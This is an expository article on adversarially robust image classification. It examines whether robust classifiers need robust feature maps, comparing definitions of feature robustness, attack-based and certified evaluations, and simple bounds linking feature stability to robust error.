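# Whether adversarially robust classification requires learning robust feature maps

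## Adversarial examples, feature maps and the question

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier return the wrong label. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way are very vulnerable to such alterations, and a decade of work has only partly solved the problem.

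Most such classifiers first turn the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then work out the label from that list. The idea that robust classification requires learning robust features combines several claims, which can be true or false separately. One is that a classifier can withstand small hostile changes to its input only if its features stay nearly the same under those changes. Another, which seems to follow from the first, is that learning such features is the hard part of building a robust classifier.

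### Adversarial examples and robust error

CIFAR-10, a common test bed, is a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker moves every number in a photograph of a truck up or down by at most 8, a person still sees the truck, perhaps with a faint grain over it, but an ordinary network will almost certainly label it as something else. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robustness tests, the standardly trained network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, and 0.0% once an attacker may make changes of this size. Attacks also work on physical objects. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions small stickers on traffic signs that make a self-driving car's classifier err.

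The change to the picture is called the adversarial perturbation, and the largest size allowed is the radius, ε. Two distances are commonly used to measure this size. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the truck example has an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

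A classifier can be robust in one distance and not in another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it states both the distance and the radius. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ rule allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for the same photographs. An attacker limited to that ℓ2 radius can change a single number by half its range, which the ℓ∞ rule forbids.

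Ordinary error is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels as they stand. Robust error is the share for which some perturbation within the radius gives a wrong label. With x for the input, y for its true label and f for the classifier,

$$\text{robust error} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')\neq y\,\right].$$

Robust error is never smaller than ordinary error, because the attacker can leave the picture unchanged. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. For the standard network above, ordinary error is about 5% and robust error is 100%. The formula holds the label y fixed while the picture x changes, so it makes sense only for radii too small to turn a picture of a truck into a picture of something else.

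### Training against attacks, and testing with them

Standard training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss L on the training pictures as they are (the loss is a penalty that grows as the network's output gets further from the right label). Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big).$$

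The inner maximum represents the attacker. For each training picture, it selects the version within the radius that has the highest loss, and the outer minimum then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those versions. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice it is approximated with a few steps of gradient search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, use one step for most of the training and three at the end. They cite earlier estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

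Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust models for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, with standardly trained networks of the same architecture. The robust models' accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower on average.

The usual gradient search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the picture or from a random point within the radius. For the ℓ∞ distance, each step finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves every value slightly in that direction, and brings the result back within the radius if it has left. A test repeats this perhaps 20 to 100 times. If the search finds a point that the classifier mislabels, the classifier has failed on that picture.

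If the search finds no adversarial example for an image, the image counts toward the classifier's robust accuracy, even though the search may have missed one. The robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that attacking each input several times from random starting points can raise the success rate by 10% or more, which tightens the bound.

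AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is now the standard test. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are refinements of PGD with different loss functions, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran it on classifiers from earlier papers, robust accuracy was lower than those papers had reported in 48 of 49 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in 8.

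For fairly robust networks, the gap between measured accuracy under a decent attack and under a strong one is modest. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 pictures. Accuracy falls from 46.5% to 42.2% for the weakest, a ResNet-101, and from 63.9% to 62.3% for the strongest, a Swin-L. The gap can be enormous when there is gradient masking, which means that a defence makes gradients a poor guide to adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defence that combines a network's intermediate features at several noisy image resolutions. Standard techniques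 for tailoring attacks to a defence reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. The second entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its unusual architecture. Only a proof gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs for which a verifier (a program that checks the whole region within the radius) proves the classifier robust. One small network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%.

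A claimed example of a robust classifier without robust features is only as convincing as the attack or proof used to show that the classifier is robust.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer that the leaderboard does not list. On ImageNet with the smaller radius of 4/255, Bunzel gives 62.12% under AutoAttack for the top leaderboard model. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% under the same attack with a billion-parameter network and more than a billion training images.

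### Feature maps and heads

A classifier can be written as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where the feature map φ turns the input into a vector of numbers and the head h turns that vector into a label. In a deep network, the feature map is usually everything before the last layer, which includes nearly all the weights. The head is then a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. The mathematics also allows other splits, such as one halfway through the network, which would leave more of the computation in the head.

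Roughly, a feature map is robust if, on all but a small share γ of inputs, no perturbation within the radius ε moves the feature vector by a tolerance δ or more. Allowing some exceptions is reasonable because even the best CIFAR-10 classifiers still fail on about a quarter of the pictures. A map that sends every picture to the same vector is perfectly robust but gives the head no information, so the maps of interest must also have useful features, meaning features correlated with the label.

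Stable features and stable labels may go together, but they don't have to. The label can stay the same when a feature changes a lot, if the head gives that feature no weight. It can also change when the feature vector barely moves, if the vector was already close to the head's boundary between two classes.

The view that robustness is decided in the feature map goes back at least to Wang, Gao and Qi's *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (2016). The paper splits the classifier in the way just described, and does the same to the human annotator whose labels the classifier is supposed to match. Someone deciding whether a handwritten digit is a "0" doesn't need the background pixels, so two images that differ only there are identical in the annotator's feature space. If a classifier's features do respond to the background, an attacker may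 be able to change its prediction by altering only those pixels. Wang, Gao and Qi concluded that feature learning has the most influence on a classifier's robustness. By their theorems, a single unnecessary feature can be enough to make a classifier non-robust in their strict sense.

That strict sense is based on human judgments of similarity, while most later work uses a radius in pixel space. The two are not interchangeable. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. People mostly agreed with one another, but each of the four classifiers matched their choices about half the time, no better than chance, on the pictures built around its own disagreements. So a classifier can do well within a pixel radius and still classify pictures differently from people, and a result about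 robustness relative to a human annotator does not automatically apply to robustness within a pixel radius.

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) pursued a similar idea in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, which was to find robust features first and then put a classifier on top of them. Their reasons were largely practical. Learning a model that is both robust and accurate had proved extremely hard, and finding the features first might separate the two difficulties. It might also take less computation than training a robust model directly. And if the classifier is reasonably Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the features, then robust features should yield a robust model.

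"A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features" requires only that a feature be robust and vary across the data, which rules out the constant map. As the paper acknowledges, these conditions don't guarantee that a feature contains any information about the labels. However, the features it constructed, using a spectral method on a graph of distances between data points, seemed to contain enough in its experiments.

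Their argument is that a classifier built on robust features will be robust. This makes learning robust features a promising approach, but it doesn't settle whether a classifier can be robust without them.

### Four readings of "requires"

Asking whether there are others is the same as asking whether robust classification requires robust features, and that question has at least four possible meanings.

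1. The existence reading: if a robust classifier exists for a task, then some robust feature map for that task exists too, whether or not the classifier makes use of it.
2. The internal reading: the classifier's own features, the numbers that its head receives, must be robust.
3. The learned reading: those features must come out of training, and a map that someone fixed in advance will not do.
4. The training reading: whatever may be possible in principle, training in practice arrives at a robust classifier only by finding robust features.

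The existence reading is a claim about functions and has to be settled by proof. No measurement on a trained network could refute it, because failing to find a robust map in one place does not rule out one elsewhere. It is also quite permissive, since it does not specify how to find the map or require the map to be useful for other tasks.

The internal reading is a stronger claim, and whether it is true may depend on where one splits the network into a feature map and the layers that follow. A single classifier with low robust error whose features change sharply under small perturbations would refute the internal reading for that split, but not the existence reading.

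Under the learned reading, the contrast is between features shaped by training and features fixed beforehand, either by hand design or by random weights. A robust classifier with a fixed map and a trained head would be a counterexample, even if the fixed map were perfectly robust. Some cases fall in between. Garg and colleagues compute their features from the dataset without using labels or training a network, and whether that counts as learning is partly a matter of definition.

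The training reading concerns what happens when people run adversarial training or a similar method. It can hold even if the internal reading fails, because someone might construct a robust classifier with unstable features by hand, while gradient descent on real pictures never comes close to it. Finding robust features inside adversarially trained networks would be consistent with the training reading, but would not establish that training produces robust classifiers only by learning such features. That would also require some reason to think that a training run that failed to find such features would have failed to produce a robust classifier.

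## What makes a feature map robust

On the internal reading, the head of a robust classifier must receive stable feature values. Whether that is true depends partly on what "stable" means. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and even a very simple feature can be stable under one but not another.

### Radius, tolerance and failure probability

Garg and colleagues define robustness for a single feature f, which is a function from inputs to real numbers. Given a data distribution D and a distance, f is (ε, δ, γ)-robust if

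$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\,\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } |f(x)-f(x')|\ge\delta\,\right]\le\gamma.$$

An input counts as a failure if some x′ within the radius changes the feature by δ or more, and γ is the maximum allowed share of failures. For a map with many features, the length of the difference between the two feature vectors replaces |f(x) − f(x′)|.

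Calling a feature robust means little without giving the radius, the tolerance and γ, because every feature is robust for some choice of the three. For example, every feature passes when γ = 1. A larger radius can only increase the share of failures, and a larger tolerance can only reduce it.

If f is a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 means the label flips. Garg and colleagues point out that an attacker can then reduce the classifier's accuracy by at most γ. A classifier with an ordinary error of 5% and a γ of 20% therefore has a robust error of at most 25%.

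Two kinds of worthless feature pass this test, constant features and bounded features divided by a large enough number. For example, if f takes values between 0 and 1, then f/11 can never move by as much as 0.1, so it is (ε, 0.1, 0)-robust at every radius. But the division doesn't make anything safer, because a head can multiply by 11 and recover f with all its weaknesses.

### Four ways to exclude worthless features

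Garg and colleagues add a condition on variance. Across a dataset of n points, the squared deviations of the feature from its mean must add up to 1. This excludes constant features, and it undoes any division, because the feature must be scaled back up to meet the condition. A typical deviation is then 1/√n, which provides a scale for judging the tolerance δ. In their definition for whole datasets, the attacker perturbs all n points at once, and the list of n feature values may move by at most δ in ℓ2 distance, so at least 99% of the values change by at most 10δ/√n. When δ = 0.1, this bound equals a full typical deviation, so the guarantee is only informative for tolerances well below 0.1.

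The variance condition does not rule out features that are constant on nearly all inputs. A feature can have the required variance if it is zero almost everywhere and very large on one small clump of inputs. If the clump and everything within ε of it contain less than a fraction γ of the data, the feature still meets the definition.

Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, drop the tolerance. They choose a set of "pure" inputs and require the feature to keep exactly the same value throughout the ball of radius ε around each of them. Dividing the feature by a large number no longer makes it qualify, because even a tiny change violates the definition. A constant feature still qualifies, as they note. The definition suits features with a few discrete values, such as the dominant colour of a traffic sign. When Eykholt and colleagues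 searched for perturbations of up to 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale) that changed the output of their colour extractor, they found none for about 75% of their Stop sign pictures, which corresponds to a γ of at least roughly 0.25. The pictures that failed were of poorer quality, and many were very dark. The last-layer features of an ordinary neural network would fail nearly everywhere, because almost any change to the input changes them slightly.

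In Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, robustness depends on the label. The labels y are −1 and +1, and each feature is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if its correlation with the label, E[y·f(x)], is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker moves each input in the worst direction:

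$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x')\,\right]>0.$$

The feature may move a great deal under attack, as long as it still points towards the right label on average. (The paper uses the letter γ for this correlation, and Eykholt and colleagues use it for a radius. Neither is a failure probability.)

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, measure how much information an attack destroys. The mutual information I(X; f(X)) measures how well the input and the feature predict each other. If the feature has finitely many values, it equals the entropy of those values, which is 1 bit for two equally likely values and 2 bits for four. The attacker may shift the whole distribution of inputs, from X to X′, provided that no input moves further than ε. The vulnerability of the feature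 is the largest loss the attacker can cause:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(f)=\sup_{X'}\big[\,I(X;f(X))-I(X';f(X'))\,\big].$$

Rescaling the feature does not change this quantity, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues proposed it. They also object that the correlation test needs labels and that exact invariance restricts features to discrete values. Under their definition, a constant feature has zero vulnerability because it has no information to lose. Vulnerability therefore has to be considered together with the information the feature initially had, as in the paper's lower bound on the error of any classifier built on the feature.

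### One feature, four verdicts

A small example shows that the definitions differ. Suppose the input is a single number, equally likely to be −5.1, −4.9, 4.9 or 5.1. The label is the input's sign, +1 or −1, and the attacker's radius is 0.5. Let the feature f be 3 for inputs of 5 or more and 1 for inputs from 0 up to 5, with f(x) = −f(−x) for negative inputs. The attacker can push 4.9 above 5 and 5.1 below it, so f can change between 1 and 3. For the negative inputs, f can likewise change between −1 and −3, but no perturbation can change the sign of f.

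The variance of f is 5, so scaling it to unit variance turns its values into ±0.45 and ±1.34 and reduces the attacker's change from 2 to 0.89. The verdicts below use a tolerance of 0.5.

| Definition | The feature f | f divided by 100 | A constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parameters only | fails on every input (moves by 2) | passes (moves by 0.02) | passes |
| With unit variance | fails on every input (moves by 0.89) | same as f | excluded |
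| Exact invariance | fails on every input | same as f | passes |
| Correlation after attack | passes (falls from 0.89 to 0.45) | same as f | excluded |
| Information loss | loses 1 bit of 2 | same as f | loses nothing |

A head that outputs the sign of f classifies every input correctly under every allowed perturbation. The classifier is therefore perfectly robust, even though its only feature fails on 100% of inputs under the first three definitions in the table. This classifier is a counterexample to the internal reading if "robust" means stable to within half a standard deviation, but not if it means that the feature stays correlated with the label under attack. The information measure gives an intermediate result, because the attack destroys half of the feature's information but the remaining bit is exactly the label.

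The definitions also disagree in the other direction. If a coin toss decides each input's label, the correlation falls to zero, but the results for stability and information stay the same because neither involves labels.

The correlation test also has a weakness, because it averages over inputs. A two-valued feature that matches the label after attack on 72.5% of inputs has the same attacked correlation as f, 0.45. But a head that relied on this feature would have a robust error of 27.5%, compared with zero for f. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that their definition counts some mixtures of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one as useful non-robust features, which isn't what they intuitively mean by the term.

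Fixing the variance doesn't fully solve the problem of scale either. If we replace the toy feature's values 3 and −3 with 1.01 and −1.01 and keep 1 and −1, the new feature contains the same information as the old one, because the recoding is reversible. Its variance is almost exactly 1, but an attacker can now move it by only 0.01, and it passes the three-parameter test on every input.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, argue that a reversible recoding should not change how robust a feature is. They use Fisher information, which measures how quickly a feature's distribution changes with small changes in the input, and prove that a smooth one-to-one recoding does not change it. Their features are random functions of the input. If the feature is Ax plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, for a matrix A, its Fisher information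 is the sum of the squared entries of A. Shrinking A lowers this number, but it also weakens the signal relative to the noise, and no head can undo that by scaling the feature back up. The drawback, as Zhu and colleagues observe, is that Fisher information captures average sensitivity to very small changes, while an attacker chooses the worst change within a fixed radius.

For the internal reading, the three-parameter definition with a fixed scale is the most direct, because it concerns the numbers that the head receives and the worst the attacker can do to them. A feature map may fail this definition partly because of how its features are coded, so evidence that a robust network's features move a lot is stronger if no simple recoding would make them stable.

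### What a larger radius costs

An attacker with a larger radius can make every change available at a smaller radius, and even a small increase in radius can sharply reduce robust accuracy. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a network that had been adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's robust accuracy was 89.72% at that radius and 34.88% at 0.35.

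That drop reflects how the network was trained, and a different method may reduce it. The data also impose a limit that no method can remove. If two inputs of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either input into it. Any classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. No feature map can prevent this, because the midpoint has the same feature vector whichever input the attacker started from.

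For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, robust classification becomes hopeless at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. Any label the classifier gives that square is right for only one class, which limits robust accuracy to about 10% on a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, is far smaller.

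If the classes in a fixed, known set of inputs are more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists for that set. Eykholt and colleagues prove this by constructing a classifier that replaces each input with its nearest neighbour in the set, then classifies that neighbour. If an attacker moves a known input by at most ε, it is still more than ε from every known input of another class, so its nearest neighbour has the right label. The theorem doesn't cover attacks on inputs outside the set.

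Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, expresses the same condition in terms of regions. Robust error can be zero only if the sets of inputs in the two classes do not intersect after each is expanded by the radius. As the radius grows towards the size of the whole input space, the classifier with the lowest robust error becomes constant.

This limit is not evidence against the existence reading. When the classes are too close together, no robust classifier exists, so the question of what one requires doesn't arise.

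### Why some inputs have to fail

Setting γ to zero requires the feature to be stable on every possible input. If the feature may not move at all, only constant features meet this requirement.

If a feature has exactly the same value on any two pictures within the radius of each other, it must be constant. No pixel value differs by more than 255 between a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck and one of a frog, so 32 steps of at most 8 are enough to blend one into the other. Each picture in the sequence is within the radius of the one before it, so the feature has the same value on all of them, including the truck and the frog. The same argument applies to any other two pictures, and to any input space where steps of at most ε can connect any two points.

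Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers, using the straight line between two inputs with different labels. The label changes somewhere on that line, and at that point the classifier is not robust at any radius above zero. For inputs with discrete values, the same holds once the radius is at least as large as the smallest possible change. Their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are necessarily futile holds only for certificates meant to cover every conceivable input. Certified accuracy is a share of test images, so it can be high even though the network has a boundary among inputs that will never be photographed, such as blends of a truck and a frog.

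One way to avoid this problem is to allow a positive tolerance. If the feature may move by less than δ at each step, it can change by just under 32δ over 32 steps. A feature that differs by 1 between the truck and the frog can therefore have γ = 0, but only if the tolerance is above 1/32, or about 0.03. Features that change slowly everywhere work this way. The head still has to apply a threshold to turn them into a label, and inputs near that threshold are vulnerable to attack.

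An exactly invariant feature can vary only if the data have gaps or γ is positive. The definition requires stability only at inputs drawn from the data, but the attacker may move those inputs to points outside the data. Two data points within 2ε of each other must therefore have the same feature value, because both must agree with the midpoint. If the data fall into clusters more than 2ε apart, this constraint does not connect the clusters, and the feature can take a different value on each one.

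Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two classes are concentric spheres of radii 1 and R in a high dimension d. An attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to (R − 1)/8. With N training points from each sphere, their spectral method produces a feature map that sends the inner sphere to one point and the outer sphere to another, except for a share γ of inputs that shrinks exponentially with d for a fixed N. The attacker cannot change the features of any other input.

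When the data have no gaps, γ must be positive. For a feature with two values, γ is the share of inputs within ε of the boundary between them. The best such features have their boundary where data are scarce.

### How the failure probability grows in high dimensions

In some high-dimensional distributions, no placement of the decision boundary gives good robustness. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) study inputs made of n bits, with all 2ⁿ strings equally likely. For any classifier with an error of 0.01 without an attack, an attacker can raise the error to 0.5 by flipping at most 1.52√n bits of each input. This bound holds for every n, and 1.17√n flips are enough when n is large.

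The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how few neighbours a set of a given size can have. On the hypercube, the set with the fewest neighbours is a ball, which contains all the strings within some number of flips of a centre. The classifier is therefore least vulnerable when its errors form a ball, such as the strings with the fewest ones. For n = 10,000, the number of ones in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the errors are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, they have about 4,884 ones or fewer. An attacker who can flip 117 bits can then turn any string with up to about 5,000 ones into an error, and half of all strings meet that condition. If the errors form any other set of the same size, the attacker can reach them from at least as many strings. The 117 flips are little more than 1% of the bits, and this fraction shrinks as n grows.

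The theorem concerns a classifier's errors, but the inequality holds for any set of strings, so it applies to features too. Suppose a feature is +1 on half of the strings and −1 on the other half. Some strings outside the +1 set are within reach of it, and some strings inside are within reach of the −1 set, and all of these are failures. For large n, the inequality gives

$$\gamma\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}\right)-1,$$

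where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (here Φ is not a feature map). With 10,000 bits, γ is at least about 38% for 25 flips, 68% for 50 flips and 98% for 117 flips. The feature that comes closest to this bound reports whether ones or zeros are in the majority, and even that is unstable on nearly every input once an attacker can flip a little over 1% of the bits.

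A classifier that gives each of its two labels to half of the strings is also such a two-valued function, so its labels become unstable at the same radii as the features. Again, this does not affect the existence reading.

Diochnos and colleagues say that bounds of this kind cover only specific distributions, not those that generate images. The uniform distribution on the hypercube has no gaps, while pictures of trucks and frogs are far apart compared with the usual radii. The best robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, above 70%, would be impossible if pictures behaved like the hypercube at the radius tested. The result still shows that whether a small γ is possible at a given radius depends on the shape of the data, so a better learning method can't always achieve it.

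### Three probabilities that are easily confused with γ

The failure probability is the fraction of inputs on which a fixed feature fails when the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. Papers on robustness also use several other probabilities.

One kind of probability concerns the training sample. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm may receive an unrepresentative sample, so its guarantee holds only with a certain confidence. Gourdeau's definition of robust learning includes both kinds of probability. With high probability over the training sample, the algorithm must output a classifier that fails under attack on only a small share of inputs. More training data can raise the confidence arbitrarily close to 1, but it cannot push γ below a limit set by the geometry of the data.

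A theorem of Garg and colleagues also has both kinds. For a large enough training set whose graph of distances meets a certain condition, the theorem gives each input its own tolerance. With probability 0.95 over the training set, the resulting feature exceeds that tolerance on at most 5% of inputs. Garg and colleagues then set a single tolerance for all inputs at 20 times the average. At most 5% of inputs can have a tolerance above that, so adding the two groups of exceptions gives γ = 0.1, and the 0.95 is not part of this sum.

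Some work measures how often a perturbation drawn at random from the ball changes the output. This property, called probabilistic robustness, is much weaker than robustness to every perturbation in the ball. Take a feature that adds up the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, each multiplied by 1/√3072. An attacker who raises every number by 8/255 moves the feature by 1.74. If each number instead goes up or down by 8/255 at random, the feature typically moves by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. With a tolerance of 1, the feature stays within tolerance under practically every random perturbation, but an attacker can push it past the tolerance on any picture whose numbers can all be raised by 8/255 without leaving the valid range.

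The last of the three concerns the certificate. Some methods, including smoothing certificates, estimate a classifier's behaviour around an input from random samples, and the estimate can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets, say one in a thousand. This probability is over the certifier's random samples, with the input and classifier held fixed. Taking more samples makes the certificate more reliable but doesn't make the classifier more robust.

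A single result could involve all four. For example, with 95% confidence over the training data, a method might produce a classifier for which 90% of inputs receive a certificate. Each certificate might have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and guarantee an unchanged label under 99% of random perturbations. Only the 90% is related to γ, and even that would be the share of inputs stable against random perturbations, which is not the guarantee in the definition.

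### Same label as before, or correct label

All the stability tests compare a feature's value after the attack with its value before. One can test a classifier the same way, or check whether its label is correct. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three tests. When an attacker changes x into x', one can compare the classifier's new label with its old label, with the true label of x, or with the true label of x'. The usual definition of robust error uses the second comparison, since it holds the true label y fixed.

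The three agree if the classifier is right about x and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Otherwise, they can differ greatly.

Suppose the true rule labels a string of random bits positive if five particular bits are all 1, and an algorithm learns a stricter rule that also requires 45 other bits to be 1. To change the learned rule's label from negative to positive, an attacker must switch on all of the 50 bits that are off, about 25 on average, so the rule looks very robust by the first test. It is fragile by the third test, because an attacker who switches on only the missing bits among the original five, two or three on average, makes the string truly positive while the learned rule still labels it negative.

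The tests can also be too harsh. Gourdeau considers rules of the same type when the attacker can flip one bit and the learned rule is identical to the true one. If the rule requires three bits to be 1, an eighth of random strings satisfy it, and flipping one of those bits makes any of them negative. Another three eighths are one flip away from satisfying it. The true rule therefore has a robust error of 50% under the usual definition, while a classifier that always answers "negative" has a robust error of only 12.5%, although it has learned nothing. Under the third test, the true rule has no error at any radius, because it always gives the correct label for the altered string it receives.

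The appropriate test depends on whether a perturbation within the radius can change the true label. Gourdeau judges that CIFAR-10 classes such as "boat" and "dog" are generally too far apart for this to happen, but that a few extra strokes could turn some MNIST digits into an eight.

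## What the definitions alone prove

Proof alone can settle two parts of the question: whether every robust classifier has a robust feature map, and whether robust features are enough to make a classifier robust.

### The label as a feature

A classifier's label is a number computed from the input, so it is itself a feature. Take a classifier with a robust error of 26%, about the best anyone has achieved on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. On the other 74% of pictures, the label is correct under every allowed perturbation. It is also correct without one, so on those pictures the label never changes. The label is therefore a feature map with the same radius, a tolerance of zero and a failure probability of at most 26%. (Here a tolerance of zero means that any change at all counts as a failure.)

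The classifier's label is also a useful feature by the correlation test of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the two classes are equally common and coded −1 and +1, and the robust error is γ. After the worst perturbation, the product of the true label and the classifier's label is +1 on a share 1 − γ of inputs and −1 on the rest. Its average is therefore 1 − 2γ, which is positive for any robust error below one half.

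The existence reading is therefore true for every task, distance and radius. It is also nearly trivial, because the robust feature map is just the classifier, so getting robust features this way requires building a robust classifier first. The argument gives little support to the internal reading. It applies only if we split the network after its final step, so that the head only copies the label. The features that the last layer receives could still be unstable.

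The label's failure probability can be lower than the robust error, because an input with a wrong but stable label adds only to the robust error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within the perturbation radius of its decision boundary. In the paper's example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no ordinary error but a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible on this task, but its label never changes and so contains no information about the input.

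### From stable features to a stable label

Robust features do not guarantee a robust model, which answers a question from a reviewer of the paper by Garg and colleagues. For example, the feature map can be the identity, so that the features are the pixel values. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε moves this feature vector by exactly ε, so the map has a failure probability of zero for any tolerance above ε. The head is then the whole network, and it can be an ordinary network with a robust error of 100%.

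If the features don't move at all, the head doesn't matter. Suppose that on all but a share γ of inputs, every allowed perturbation leaves the feature vector exactly as it was. The head then receives the same numbers before and after the attack and returns the same label, so on those inputs an attack can't cause a new error. It follows that

$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \text{ordinary error}+\gamma.$$

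This holds for any head, even a deep network that is not itself robust. Eykholt and colleagues prove the general result that any function of an invariant feature is invariant on the same inputs. They also prove that a classifier combining several features is stable wherever all of those features are, with a radius equal to the smallest of theirs. In their traffic-sign example, the colour red narrows the label to "Stop" or "Do Not Enter", and the shape decides between them.

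An input can fail for the combination only if it fails for at least one feature, so if k features each fail on a share γ of inputs, the combination fails on at most kγ. If colour and shape each fail on 25% of pictures, the combination fails on at most 50%, and on only 25% if both fail on the same dark pictures. The bound is little use for a network with hundreds of features. With 512 features and a γ of 1%, it gives 512%, so it is better to measure how far the whole feature vector moves.

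Features that may move a little require an assumption about the head. For two classes, suppose the head computes a score whose sign gives the label. The score is L-Lipschitz if it changes by at most L times the distance that the feature vector moves. Define the margin of an input as its score multiplied by its true label (−1 or +1), so that misclassified inputs have negative margins. If the feature vector moves by less than δ, the margin falls by less than Lδ. An attack can therefore succeed only where the features fail or the margin was small to begin with:

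$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \gamma+\Pr\left[\text{margin}\le L\delta\right].$$

For example, let the score be 3 times the first feature minus 4 times the second. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the vector (3, −4), which is 5. If the tolerance is 0.1, an attack changes the score by less than 0.5 on any input where the features are stable. Suppose the features are unstable on 5% of inputs, the classifier mislabels 4% without an attack, and another 6% have margins between 0 and 0.5. The robust error is then at most 5% + 4% + 6% = 15%.

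Shrinking the features can't improve this bound, because the head's weights must grow by the same factor to keep the score the same, so Lδ is still 0.5.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a version for linear heads with many classes. For each rival class, they divide the difference between the predicted class's score and the rival's by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The result is the distance from the input's feature vector to the boundary with that rival. If no allowed perturbation moves the feature vector further than the smallest of these distances, the predicted label can't change.

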